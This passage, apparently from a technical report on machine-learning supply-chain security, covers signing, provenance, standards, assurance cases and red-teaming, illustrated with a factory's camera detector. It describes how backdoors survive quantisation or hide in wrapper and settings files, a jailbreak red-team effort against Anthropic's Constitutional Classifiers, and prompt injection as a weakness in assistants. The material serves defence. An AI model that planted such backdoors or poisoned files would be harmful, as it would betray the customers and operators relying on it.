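The publisher then signs the manifest, so a single signature covers all three files. They can sign with a long-term key, which somebody might steal, or with a service called Sigstore. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in through an existing account and gets a certificate for one signature. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) describes how Sigstore records the certificate and signature in a log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. A thief who takes over the account can sign files, but the signature will appear in the log. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* therefore advises publishers to watch the log for signatures they didn't make.

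Before loading the model, the customer's software checks that the signature is valid, appears in the log and belongs to the expected publisher. It then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. If anyone has changed a number in settings.json, the file's hash no longer matches and the software refuses to load the model.

Signatures and provenance records help only if someone checks them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports that KServe, a widely used system for running models on clusters, doesn't verify the models it downloads from storage services or Hugging Face. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but its customers have to set up the check themselves. Kliukovkin found that hashing a model while it downloads adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while hashing it in a separate pass afterwards adds up to 53%.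 For a 40-minute download, the first method adds about two seconds and the second up to 21 minutes.

### What a signature doesn't cover

A valid signature shows who published the files and that nobody has changed them since signing. It doesn't show that the model is good or that the publisher is honest. A supplier can correctly sign a detector that contains a backdoor, even a provably undetectable one. An honest publisher can also sign malware by accident, as LiteLLM did in October 2026.

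The signature may also be on a different file from the one the customer runs. The developer signs only the original weights of a language model, and somebody else usually makes the quantised copies that people run on their own computers. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the person who makes the copy can sign it too, but a dishonest person can add a backdoor before signing.

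Someone else could repeat the conversion and check that they get exactly the same file. This works well for ordinary software. In continuous tests, over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, come out identical when rebuilt. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most popular GGUF repositories in August 2026 and found that none recorded everything needed to reproduce a model file exactly.

The missing details can be as small as a setting that controls whether a processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. For example, 1.1 × 1.1 − 1.2 gives 0 if the processor rounds 1.21 to one decimal place before subtracting, but 0.01 if it rounds only the final result, to two places. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild files from four repositories. Using only the published details, they reproduced none of the files in a popular 4-bit format. Once they had worked out the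 rounding setting and, for some models, how precisely the publisher had stored each block of weights, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on ordinary PC processors.

An exact match proves that nobody tampered with the conversion, but it doesn't protect against original weights designed to become harmful when quantised. The factory's vendor converts its own detector, so it can sign the finished files that go into the cameras without having to trust an outside converter.

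### Poisoning the files around the model

The manifest has to cover more than the weights. Suppose the camera's settings file has it reject any part with a defect score above 0.5. Somebody who raises that threshold to 0.95 will get many cracked parts past the camera without changing the detector.

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested a better-hidden version of this attack on language models and models that also read images. They left the weights alone and changed a settings file and the wrapper, which is the code that prepares the prompt and formats the answer. The wrapper altered the model's answers only if a hidden marker in the wrapper's code matched a value in the settings file, so the attack would have been hard to spot by inspecting either file alone.

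On five recent models, the altered text appeared in 91% to 100% of answers. When the publisher signed the weights but not the wrapper or settings, it still appeared in 75% to 82%. The wrapper's hidden check worked the same way in both cases, so the drop doesn't mean that signing the weights gave partial protection. Arif and colleagues attribute the differences to how the software displayed, read and filtered the answers.

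The paper argues that signing the whole bundle would stop the attack, but it doesn't report a test. The argument holds if an outsider changes the files after an honest publisher has signed them and the customer checks for that publisher's signature, but not if the publisher is the attacker. The attack also has a practical weakness, since it needs a secret key that isn't in the published files and that the attacker has to get into the victim's settings.

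### Records of how a model was made

A build attestation is a signed record of how a file was built. The best-known framework for these records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA record identifies the system that built the file, the instructions and settings it used, and the hashes of the components that went into the file.

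Such a record could have exposed LiteLLM's poisoned release in March 2026, because a stolen publishing token alone wouldn't have let the attacker produce one from the company's own build system. A customer who required a record would have refused the package. A record would have helped against the October attack only if it identified the repository that supplied the code as well as the one that ran the release process, and if somebody noticed that the supplying repository's name was slightly wrong.

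A bill of materials lists what a product contains, and AI versions can include models as well as software libraries. If the factory's vendor had one for every release, it could check within minutes whether any of them included LiteLLM 1.82.8. But *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that these lists don't record which tools made a change or whether a person reviewed it.

*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that neither kind of record identifies the site that delivered a file. This matters because attackers can upload a malicious file to a different site under a genuine file's name. In late 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI. PyTorch's test versions used a genuine package of the same name from PyTorch's own site, but the installer gave priority to the one on PyPI. Smith and Ingram report that the fake stole environment variables and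 files from users' home directories. Requesting a package by its hash as well as its name prevents this kind of substitution.

Popular model repositories are far from keeping full build records. In Liu and Tsai's census, publishers specified even the version of the conversion software they had used in only 19 of 198 repositories.

### Updating the factory's cameras

Each camera should hold the vendor's public key in storage that its owner can't change, and use that key to check the signature on the whole update before installing anything. This stops an outsider from getting a false update installed, which Ollama's Windows updater would have allowed because it lacked this check.

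An old model's signature stays valid after a better version comes out. Suppose version 7 of a camera's crack detector fixes a weakness that let a certain sticker hide cracks. Someone who controls the camera's network connection could send it the signed version 6 again and bring the weakness back. Rollback protection prevents this. A hardware counter that can only go up stores the highest version number installed, and the camera refuses anything lower. If version 8 is worse than version 7, the vendor has to sign version 7 again as version 9 to restore it. The camera should raise the counter only after a new version has started properly, or a failed update could leave it with nothing it is allowed to run.

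An attacker might block updates instead. The vendor can detect this by having each camera report its version and following up on any that fall behind.

Staged release limits the harm from an update that is correctly signed but faulty. Without it, a bad detector could reach every connected camera almost at once. A vendor with 400 cameras could update four first, then 40, then the rest. If each camera sees 100 cracked parts a day and a conversion error raises the detector's miss rate from 2% to 10%, the first four cameras would miss about 40 cracked parts a day instead of eight. The factories would notice this if they checked a large enough sample of the passed parts by hand. If all 400 cameras had been updated, they would miss about 4,000 a day.

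### What each practice would stop

| Practice | Poisoned package release | Malicious model upload | Backdoored but correctly signed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | No | Yes, unless the harmful code is in another file | No |
| Scanner with a forbidden list | No, it checks model files | Sometimes | No |
| Loader with a permitted list | No | Usually, if the harmful code is in the pickle file | No |
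| Isolated machine with no network | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | No |
| Signature on the whole bundle | Only if the attacker can't sign as the publisher | Yes, if the customer accepts only publishers it has reason to trust | No |
| Build attestation | Sometimes, if the customer checks the source | Rarely, since an attacker can truthfully record a malicious build | No |
| Bill of materials | No, but it helps to find affected products | No | No |
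| Repeating the conversion | No | No | Only if the backdoor was added during conversion |
| Rollback protection | No | No | Only if it is an old version that the vendor has replaced |
| Staged release | Limits how many cameras are affected | Limits how many cameras are affected | Only if the trigger appears during the trial |

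## Surveys of practitioners and of the research literature

Surveys of companies and counts of published papers suggest that practitioners and researchers have often focused on different problems.

### What companies worried about in 2020

In 2020, a team at Microsoft interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, report that 22 of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Each organisation also picked the one attack that would affect it most:

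| Attack | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Copying the model | 6 |
| Reconstructing private data from the model | 4 |
| Backdoor | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |
| Adversarial examples in the physical world | 0 |
| Supply chain | 0 |
| Flaws in software dependencies | 0 |

The published counts add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations. Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning ranked first because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned abusive language from Twitter users.

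No respondent chose the supply chain or software dependencies, although poisoned packages have since caused some of the worst incidents. One security analyst did consider ordinary attacks such as phishing and malware the main threat, and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts also assumed that libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were already secure against attacks on models.

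Of the 28 organisations, 22 worked in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and banking, where security matters more than usual, so the average company was probably less prepared. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) reports a similar emphasis on ordinary security in 15 interviews. Thirteen people mentioned an ordinary defence such as encryption or passwords, while eight mentioned one specific to machine learning.

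### How many practitioners had seen an attack

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners, and 24 of them (17.3%) said that somebody had got round their AI systems at least once. When the researchers asked what had happened, most of the answers didn't describe an attack on a model:

| What the respondent described | Respondents |
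|---|---|
| Attack on machine learning | 5 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other ordinary attack, such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
| Nothing clear enough to classify | 9 |

Three of the five attacks on machine learning involved misleading inputs, and two involved poisoning. In one poisoning case, a partner company's employees felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged their work labelling training data. The factory's vendor relies on people to label its doubtful frames, so it could have the same problem.

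Two of the other cases involved self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Without those two, three of 139 people, or about 2%, described a likely attack on a model. Including them and counting all nine unclear answers as attacks would raise the figure to 10%.

This is a good reason to be careful with polls published by security vendors. Pollsters who asked only whether a company had suffered an AI security incident could have reported the 17% without describing the incidents. Vendors benefit from a broad definition of an incident, and they may also recruit respondents from their own customers.

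Grosse and Bieringer's team included an invented threat in their questionnaire, training data that deletes the model after training, to catch people who call everything serious. Respondents rated it significantly less relevant than the real attacks, though a few were very concerned about it. The team recruited unpaid volunteers through their own contacts and online groups, including one for a toolkit that tests models against attacks. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little or that the topic wasn't relevant to them. The people who did answer therefore probably knew more about attacks on models than most practitioners do.

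### How much access attackers really get

Respondents who dismissed a threat often said that outsiders couldn't reach the data. Fourteen gave this reason for dismissing poisoning and 11 for dismissing adversarial examples. Much of the same team then surveyed 271 practitioners about who could see or change their training data, send inputs to their models and see the outputs. Their paper, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), compares the answers with the assumptions in papers on six common kinds of attack.

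The basic conditions for all six attacks existed in practice, but the papers often overstated what an attacker could do. Papers on poisoning and backdoors tended to assume that the attacker controlled an unrealistic share of the training data, and papers on copying a model or fooling it without access to its internals tended to assume that the attacker could make too many queries.

Suppose a published attack alters 10% of the training set. If the factory's vendor trains on 5,000 photographs, an attacker would have to change 500 of them to reproduce it. A dishonest customer whose cameras supply 1% of the photographs controls only 50. The attack might still work with 50, but an experiment with 500 doesn't establish that.

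The 2023 survey excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so it describes teams that build or train models, not companies that rent one through an API. Query limits may protect language-model services less than the survey suggests, since one thief with a stolen key sent 1.7 million requests in 13 hours. The survey also concentrated on attacks by outsiders, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the real attack surface may be larger.

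### Why companies don't defend their models

For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals. They recruited some of them at a cybersecurity conference in 2023, so the answers may be older than the publication date suggests. People with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on models, but a background in machine learning made no significant difference.

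Twelve people are too few to settle whether background has an effect. Kakkad and colleagues ran six tests of this kind and counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. If background had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 26% (1 − 0.95⁶). A common correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives about 0.8%. The two results for security, at 1.7% and 3.5%, don't meet this stricter standard, but they fit the survey of 139 practitioners, in which people who knew more about attacks on machine learning were more worried about them.

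Concern about attacks is not enough to get defences built. In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) found three main obstacles: companies gave staff little motivation or training, staff couldn't assess the risk well enough to make decisions, and the organisation's goals favoured other work. The study interviewed 21 people, according to Kakkad and colleagues. All three obstacles could plausibly arise at the factory's vendor. A developer whose manager wants the detector to catch more cracks has little reason to spend a month defending it against stickers that nobody has seen.

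### What researchers study in cloud services

Zhou and colleagues classified their 120 studies of language-model services, which comprise 52 on attacks, 50 on defences and 18 that measure or benchmark something, by the security goals they concern:

| Goal | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows its rules and the right person's instructions | 53 | 44.2% |
| Users' data and training data stay private | 46 | 38.3% |
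| The model and system prompt stay secret | 25 | 20.8% |
| The customer gets the agreed model and an honest bill | 7 | 5.8% |
| The service stays available and costs stay under control | 5 | 4.2% |
| People can trace outputs and audit the model's behaviour | 5 | 4.2% |

A study can count towards more than one goal. The last three goals together appear in only 16 studies, or 13.3%.

The real imbalance is probably larger, because Zhou and colleagues tried to find all the work on the neglected goals but included only a representative sample of work on the first goal, as there was so much of it. If they left out 200 papers on that goal alone, its true share would be 79%, and the last three goals would account for 5%.

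One researcher classified all the studies, and a second independently classified 30 of them. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. For example, if two people agree on 90% of studies and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Kappa ranged from 0.94 for the type of study to 0.71 for whether a defence had been tested against an adaptive attack.

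The figures on adaptive attacks are less certain than the others, but they are low enough to be a concern. Of 20 defences meant to keep a model to its rules, five had a full adaptive test, seven had a partial one and eight had none. When other researchers later ran adaptive tests on defences of this kind, most of the defences failed.

None of the 50 defences protects against a malicious supplier, and only one, SafeKV, protects against side channels. Both counts depend on what the search covered. Zhou and colleagues excluded papers that didn't study models as services, which probably ruled out tools such as PickleBall that check model files. Their search also ended in June 2026, so it may have missed newer defences for shared caches.

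### Why attacks get more realistic tests than defences

Of the 70 attack and measurement studies, 45 (64.3%) used a production service, meaning one with real customers. Only 15 of the 50 defence studies (30%) did. Attacking a service requires only an account, while adding a defence inside the serving engine requires the provider's permission.

Zhou and colleagues' list of defences supports this explanation. Customers can set up 20 of the 50 defences themselves, and researchers tested 12 of those (60%) on a production service, which is close to the rate for attacks. Only the provider can set up the other 30, and just three of those had such a test: OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and Google's SynthID-Text. All three came from companies that run their own services. Customers therefore have little evidence about how well most provider-side defences work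 in production.

The complaint about unrealistic access applies less to the production tests, because a researcher who attacks a language-model service through a paid account has the same access as any other customer.

Even a defence with published code can be hard to use. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) examined 35 defences for machine-learning pipelines. They checked whether they could reproduce the results and connect the software to other steps, and brought 11 into a shared test system. Some tools need extra code. For example, if a tool only labels suspicious training images, somebody has to turn those labels into a cleaned dataset before training can start. Others print a final score and produce nothing that the next step can use.

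Sharma and colleagues tried about 700 combinations of defences and found that the effect of a defence could depend on the stage at which they applied it and on the order of defences within a stage. Few researchers have looked at combinations in cloud services. Only seven of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues collected covered more than one layer of a service, and none tested how defences at different layers work together.

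### Attacks and defences on devices

For models that run on devices, Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 61 studies from 2019 to 2025 and sorted them by the main problem each one addressed:

| Problem | Attack studies | Defence studies |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling the model with altered inputs | 6 | 0 |
| Copying the model | 4 | 27 |
| Leaks of private data | 2 | 10 |
| Physical attacks, including side channels | 2 | 3 |
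| Tampering with the model or its software | 2 | 3 |
| Draining the battery or slowing the device | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 44 |

The defence counts add up to 43, not 44, so one study is missing from the breakdown. The review also gives the share of defences against copying as half in its abstract and about two thirds in its conclusion, but 27 out of 44 is 61%.

The search terms may partly explain the zero for altered inputs. The search for attacks included the word "adversarial", but the search for defences did not include "robustness" or "adversarial training". It did include "trusted execution", "obfuscation" and "model protection", which suit research on copying. The general word "defence" would have matched some of the work on altered inputs, but not a paper that described its method only as making a model more robust.

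Developers also apply some defences before a model reaches a device, so a paper about them needn't mention devices. Lin, Gan and Han's 2019 method for making quantised models harder to fool is one relevant defence that the review doesn't count. An earlier survey of microcontrollers, which Tsiatsikas and colleagues summarise, lists adversarial training as practical for them. The review's count of zero therefore doesn't mean that no defence exists.

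The attack counts also depend on judgement. Tsiatsikas and colleagues classified the study by Zhou, Gao and colleagues under copying because its main contribution was the tool for converting phone models, but the study also tested altered images. Moving it would change the first two attack counts to seven and three. There are only 17 attack studies, so each one makes up about six percent of the total.

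### Attention and risk

Practitioners and researchers agree that model copying matters. It was the second most common top concern among the organisations interviewed in 2020, and most defences for devices address it. They differ most over adversarial examples, which are the subject of the largest group of attack studies on devices but were the top concern of only two organisations. No organisation chose adversarial examples in the physical world. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this may be because the organisations they interviewed didn't make things like cars or drones. A company that sells inspection cameras might have answered differently, and the same organisations might give different answers today.

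None of the 50 cloud defences or 44 device defences was designed to stop resource exhaustion. An operator can still cap the length of answers or set a spending limit without relying on published research. Prompt injection has many published defences, but none reliably makes a model ignore hostile text. Paper counts are therefore a poor guide to risk, and a company worried about its bill would learn more from its request logs.

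## Standards, audits and assurance cases

Standards and laws can make companies deal with attacks they would otherwise ignore. Some of these documents only name the attacks, while others list precautions, describe how to run an organisation, or impose legal duties.

### Lists of attacks and precautions

The catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues gives each attack a definition and an ID. MITRE's ATLAS is a similar public catalogue that includes real incidents. *Towards Secure MLOps* used ATLAS to map attacks onto each stage of a company's model pipeline, but had to fill some gaps from other sources. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for developers, lists ten main risks for language-model applications, including prompt injection and "unbounded consumption" (resource exhaustion). A team can use lists like these to check whether it has forgotten anything, but a company can't pass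 or fail them.

Precautions are easier to audit. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, is a European standard for AI products. ETSI, a European standards body, adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting standards. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and the difference matters in an audit:

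| Required | Recommended |
|---|---|
| Test every released model as part of a security assessment | Use independent testers with relevant skills |
| Repeat the evaluations on a released model before using it | Treat a major update as a new version and test it again |
| Keep an inventory of models, data and other assets | Make sure that staff can restore a known good state |
| Publish hashes of model files supplied to others | Share test results with the company that runs the system |

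A vendor could meet every requirement of the standard using only its own staff as testers. It might also argue that a retrained detector is just an update. The standard requires developers to design systems that withstand hostile inputs, but sets no limit on how many altered images a model may get wrong. An auditor can therefore check that a test took place, but has no pass mark for the result.

According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on a British government code of practice and guidelines from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and America's cybersecurity agency, CISA. Those guidelines are voluntary and were first published in 2023 with partner agencies in other countries.

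NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of ordinary security controls, to AI by writing overlays. Each overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and explains how to apply them. In a January outline, NIST (2026) proposed linking each control to the attacks in the Vassilev catalogue that it counters. One of its examples, a model that reads sensor data and predicts when a machine will fail, is close to the factory's system. The outline is written for organisations that already have NIST's "moderate" set of controls in place, which a small camera vendor may well not have.

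NIST planned to publish a draft of this overlay by June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. On 20 October 2026, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still had only the outline and an earlier concept paper. NIST had just renamed the project because a presidential order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Organisations can choose which of NIST's suggestions to adopt.

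### Certifying the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. A company can pay an outside body to certify that it complies. The auditor typically reads documents, interviews staff and checks a sample of records. Zhou and colleagues found that the standard's controls deal with almost every security goal only at the level of the management system. A certificate can show that the vendor has a procedure for assessing attacks on its detector and follows it, but not that the detector resists those attacks.

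### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to resist poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Most systems already on sale when the rules start to apply to them are exempt until their design changes significantly.

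The factory's detector probably isn't high-risk, because the amendment excludes systems that only do quality control unrelated to safety. That exclusion wouldn't cover cameras sold to stop a press when a worker's hand is inside. The machinery rules would apply to those cameras instead of most of the AI Act, and the European Commission has to add matching requirements to those rules by August 2028.

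Article 55 requires makers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to carry out adversarial testing and protect the models against cyberattacks. The category is meant for the most powerful models. The article might apply to the company that made the assistant's model, but not to the factory's vendor. The postponement doesn't affect Article 55.

The Cyber Resilience Act affects the vendor now. It covers products on the EU market that connect to another device or a network, including the cameras, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaw that attackers are exploiting. They report through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and described in its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take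 effect on 11 September 2026* (2026) notes that the duty also covers products sold before the rest of the law applies. The first warning is due within 24 hours and the main notification within 72, according to itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

If someone bypassed the cameras' signature check and replaced the detector at a customer's factory, the vendor would have to report it. The vendor's duty is less clear when a sticker fools the detector, because there may be no software fault to report. The remaining duties, including security assessments of new products, begin on 11 December 2027, according to Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026).

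| Document | Who must comply | Evidence it demands | One thing it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's attack catalogue | Nobody | None | Attacks on ordinary software |
| MITRE ATLAS | Nobody | None | Some attacks on model pipelines |
| OWASP's ten risks | Nobody | None | Models that don't use language, such as the detector |
| EN 304 223 | Companies that adopt it or promise it in a contract | Inventories, risk assessments, logs and test records | A pass mark for the tests |
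| The 2023 joint guidelines | Nobody | None | A way to certify that a company follows them |
| NIST's overlays | Nobody yet | Not settled | Final controls |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Companies that want the certificate | Policies, risk assessments and audit records | A security test of each model |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Mainly makers of high-risk systems, from 2027 or 2028 | Documents showing that the system resists attack | Systems that aren't high-risk |
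| AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Records of adversarial testing | Products that other companies build on the models |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Manufacturers of connected products sold in the EU | Reports of exploited flaws and severe incidents | Flaws that nobody has exploited yet |

### A gap in every framework compared

Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of frameworks: OWASP's list, ATLAS, guides from the Cloud Security Alliance, NIST's AI risk framework, ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act, and Chinese rules for generative AI. None requires a provider to let customers verify which model processed a request or how many tokens they should pay for. Most have supply-chain rules, but these cover malicious files and components, not a provider that swaps the model.

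The factory's vendor could therefore rent its large model from a well-certified provider and still receive a cheaper model than the one it pays for. Some services did not match their advertised models in the 2024 tests. The vendor can run such a test itself if the weights are public. It can also ask for attestation or detailed usage records in the contract, though a small customer may not have enough bargaining power to get them.

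### An assurance case for the camera system

An audit checks a system against requirements set by someone else, whereas in an assurance case the team makes its own argument that the system is secure enough for a particular use. The argument starts with one overall claim, divides it into smaller claims that the team can test, and gives evidence for each. It also states its assumptions, so that a reviewer knows where to look for mistakes.

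For the factory, the top claim might be that the system is secure enough to inspect ordinary metal parts, where a missed crack costs money but injures nobody. The claim should also specify the attackers it covers, which here are outsiders, dishonest suppliers, and anyone who can handle a camera for a day. It excludes a rival who buys a camera and spends weeks copying the detector, because the vendor has accepted that risk.

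The sub-claims and test results below are invented:

| Part | Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption that would defeat it if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device: software | Nobody can replace the detector in a day | Hired testers failed to load an unsigned model on three cameras | The chip's permanent start-up code has no flaw |
| Device: detector | At most 5% of cracked parts with a hostile sticker pass inspection | Testers got 6 of 300 such parts past the detector | The testers used the same detector as the cameras |
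| Update path | Cameras install only the vendor's newest release | Test cameras refused altered files and older versions | Nobody else can sign as the vendor |
| Cloud service | Other customers can't read the factory's frames or prompts | A test with two accounts found no shared cache, and cameras check the server's attestation | The provider keeps caches separate and guards its servers |
| Assistant | A document can't make the assistant change a rejection threshold | The code blocks every change until a supervisor approves it | Supervisors read what they approve |

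Some of these assumptions are easier to check than others. The vendor can repeat the cache test every week with little effort. It has no similar test for whether an attacker can sign its releases, as LiteLLM's October attackers could. The vendor could at least require two people to approve any change to its release process, and check that an attacker with one stolen login can't give both approvals.

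None of the assurance case's five sub-claims covers data poisoning through a camera, because this attack starts at the device and takes effect in the training system. Someone with access to a camera for a day could show it misleading parts to try to poison the next detector, which learns from the doubtful frames.

Zhou and colleagues warn about the same problem in cloud services, where a guarantee for one layer can fail because of other layers. For example, even if a model has a sound differential privacy guarantee, the step that removes duplicate records can reveal who was in the data. The vendor therefore needs a sub-claim for each route between parts of the system. For the training route, it could claim that no single customer's cameras can change the detector much. To test this, it could poison the frames from one customer's cameras, train a detector on them, and measure how many more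 cracked parts get through.

### How one sub-claim fails

The sub-claim about stickers looks well supported. Six out of 300 is 2%, and even allowing for chance, the true rate for stickers like these is very likely below 4%.

A reviewer then finds that the testers used the original 32-bit detector, running on a server, while the cameras run a copy quantised to 8 bits. The evidence is about a different model, so it doesn't support the sub-claim.

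The vendor runs the same 300 parts past a real camera, and only nine (3%) get through, but the testers had designed those stickers to fool the original model. When they design new stickers for the 8-bit model, 54 of 300 parts (18%) get through, so the sub-claim is false and the top claim fails with it. The vendor should also repeat its backdoor scan on the 8-bit file, in case of a conversion backdoor.

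A second camera on the other side of the part might help. If the two cameras made independent mistakes, only 0.18 × 0.18 = 3.2% of the parts would get past both, which would meet the 5% limit. But both cameras run the same detector, and an attacker can put a sticker on each side. The vendor has to test the pair together before it can claim 3.2%.

The factory could instead narrow the claim to parts from suppliers it has reason to trust, and have staff inspect the rest by hand. This is a good outcome for an assurance case, because the factory then knows what the cameras can't do.

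### Penetration tests and red-teaming

In a penetration test, the vendor hires people to break into its software and equipment within agreed limits. Red-teaming is a broader term for playing the attacker, and in AI it usually means trying to make a model misbehave. The factory's vendor needs penetration testers for the cameras, update servers and cloud accounts, and a red team for the detector and the assistant.

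A single successful attack disproves a claim that a system resists such attacks, but a failed attack is harder to interpret. If 100 randomly chosen attempts all fail, the true success rate for random attempts is probably below 3%. This limit does not apply to real attackers, who learn from their failures and can reuse an attack that works, for example by printing thousands of copies of a sticker that fools an image classifier.

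The value of a failed attack therefore depends on how hard the testers tried and what they knew. Zhou and colleagues recommend giving testers full knowledge of the defence and reporting how much computing power and how many queries they used. They also warn that researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, so the score can change if the judging model changes. For the factory's assistant, it would be better to check whether the rejection threshold changed.

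One of the largest published testing efforts examined Constitutional Classifiers, filters that Anthropic trained to block harmful requests and answers. According to Zhou and colleagues, people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the filters on a wide range of forbidden questions. This is strong evidence that the prototype resists universal jailbreaks, but some people may still have gotten answers to individual forbidden questions.

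An improved version of the filters raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%, but the version that people attacked was the prototype. A company that wants to rely on both these figures and the results of those attacks has to check that the improved version resists attacks at least as well as the prototype.

Few vendors can afford 3,000 hours of testing. If the factory's vendor pays for 100, it should give the testers a camera, the converted detector and the source code, so that they don't spend a week working out what a patient attacker would eventually learn.

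### When to review the case

Retraining a model, or only converting it again, makes the old results unreliable, so the vendor should repeat its tests on the new file.

Software can retrain too often for people to review every version. If 400 cameras each send two doubtful frames a day and the software retrains after every 500 labelled frames, it could produce a new detector more than once a day. The vendor would have to automate most of the tests and release new detectors less often, perhaps once a month, after a person has reviewed the results.

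ETSI (2026) similarly argues that audits done only at fixed times can't keep up with systems that companies retrain and update. Its specification TS 104 008 describes a method for automated, continuous checks. These could detect that a new detector hasn't been given its sticker test, but somebody still has to design the test.

Adding a dependency, such as a software library or a cloud relay, affects different evidence in an assurance case than other changes do. If a vendor starts sending its requests through a relay, it has to repeat its test for a shared cache. A new version of a library the vendor already uses can also affect the evidence, as happened with LiteLLM. NIST's draft list of controls includes an impact analysis, in which the organisation works out how a change could affect security before making it.

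A newly published attack can invalidate an assurance case even if the vendor has changed nothing. Suppose the case's cloud sub-claim relied on error correction to prevent Rowhammer attacks on a shared RTX A6000. This was reasonable in July 2026, but GPUThor bypassed error correction in August. The vendor should therefore assign someone to read about new attacks and check them against the case's list of assumptions.

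### Does compliance measure only paperwork?

Critics argue that compliance measures paperwork. A vendor could train its staff, write a risk assessment, keep an audit trail and pass an audit even if its detector misses 18% of cracked parts with stickers on them. The criticism fits ISO/IEC 42001 well because that standard covers management. It also applies to EN 304 223, which requires tests but doesn't define a failing result.

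Tekeste and colleagues acknowledge that governance frameworks give no direct technical assurance that a system is robust or safe, but argue that they require organisations to check and enforce those properties throughout development. A developer who wants a month for security tests is more likely to get it if the company needs the results for an audit.

Written procedures can also prevent attacks. A rule to revoke leaked keys, for instance, might have prevented the October attack on LiteLLM. Many publicly reported break-ins involved similar lapses, which good procedures can catch. Procedures do much less against a new adversarial sticker or a hidden backdoor. The vendor needs technical tests for these, and people who can run them.

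No public study appears to compare security incidents at organisations with and without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so whether certification reduces attacks is unknown. Comparing reported attacks could mislead, because certified companies may be better at noticing them. Suppose 100 certified companies suffer 50 attacks and notice 80% of them, while 100 similar companies without certificates suffer 100 attacks and notice 30%. The certified group would report 40 attacks and the other group 30, even though the certified group suffered half as many. Companies that choose certification may also have had better security to begin with. A more useful study would run the same penetration test on each company before certification and again a year later, and compare the change with the change at companies that never applied.
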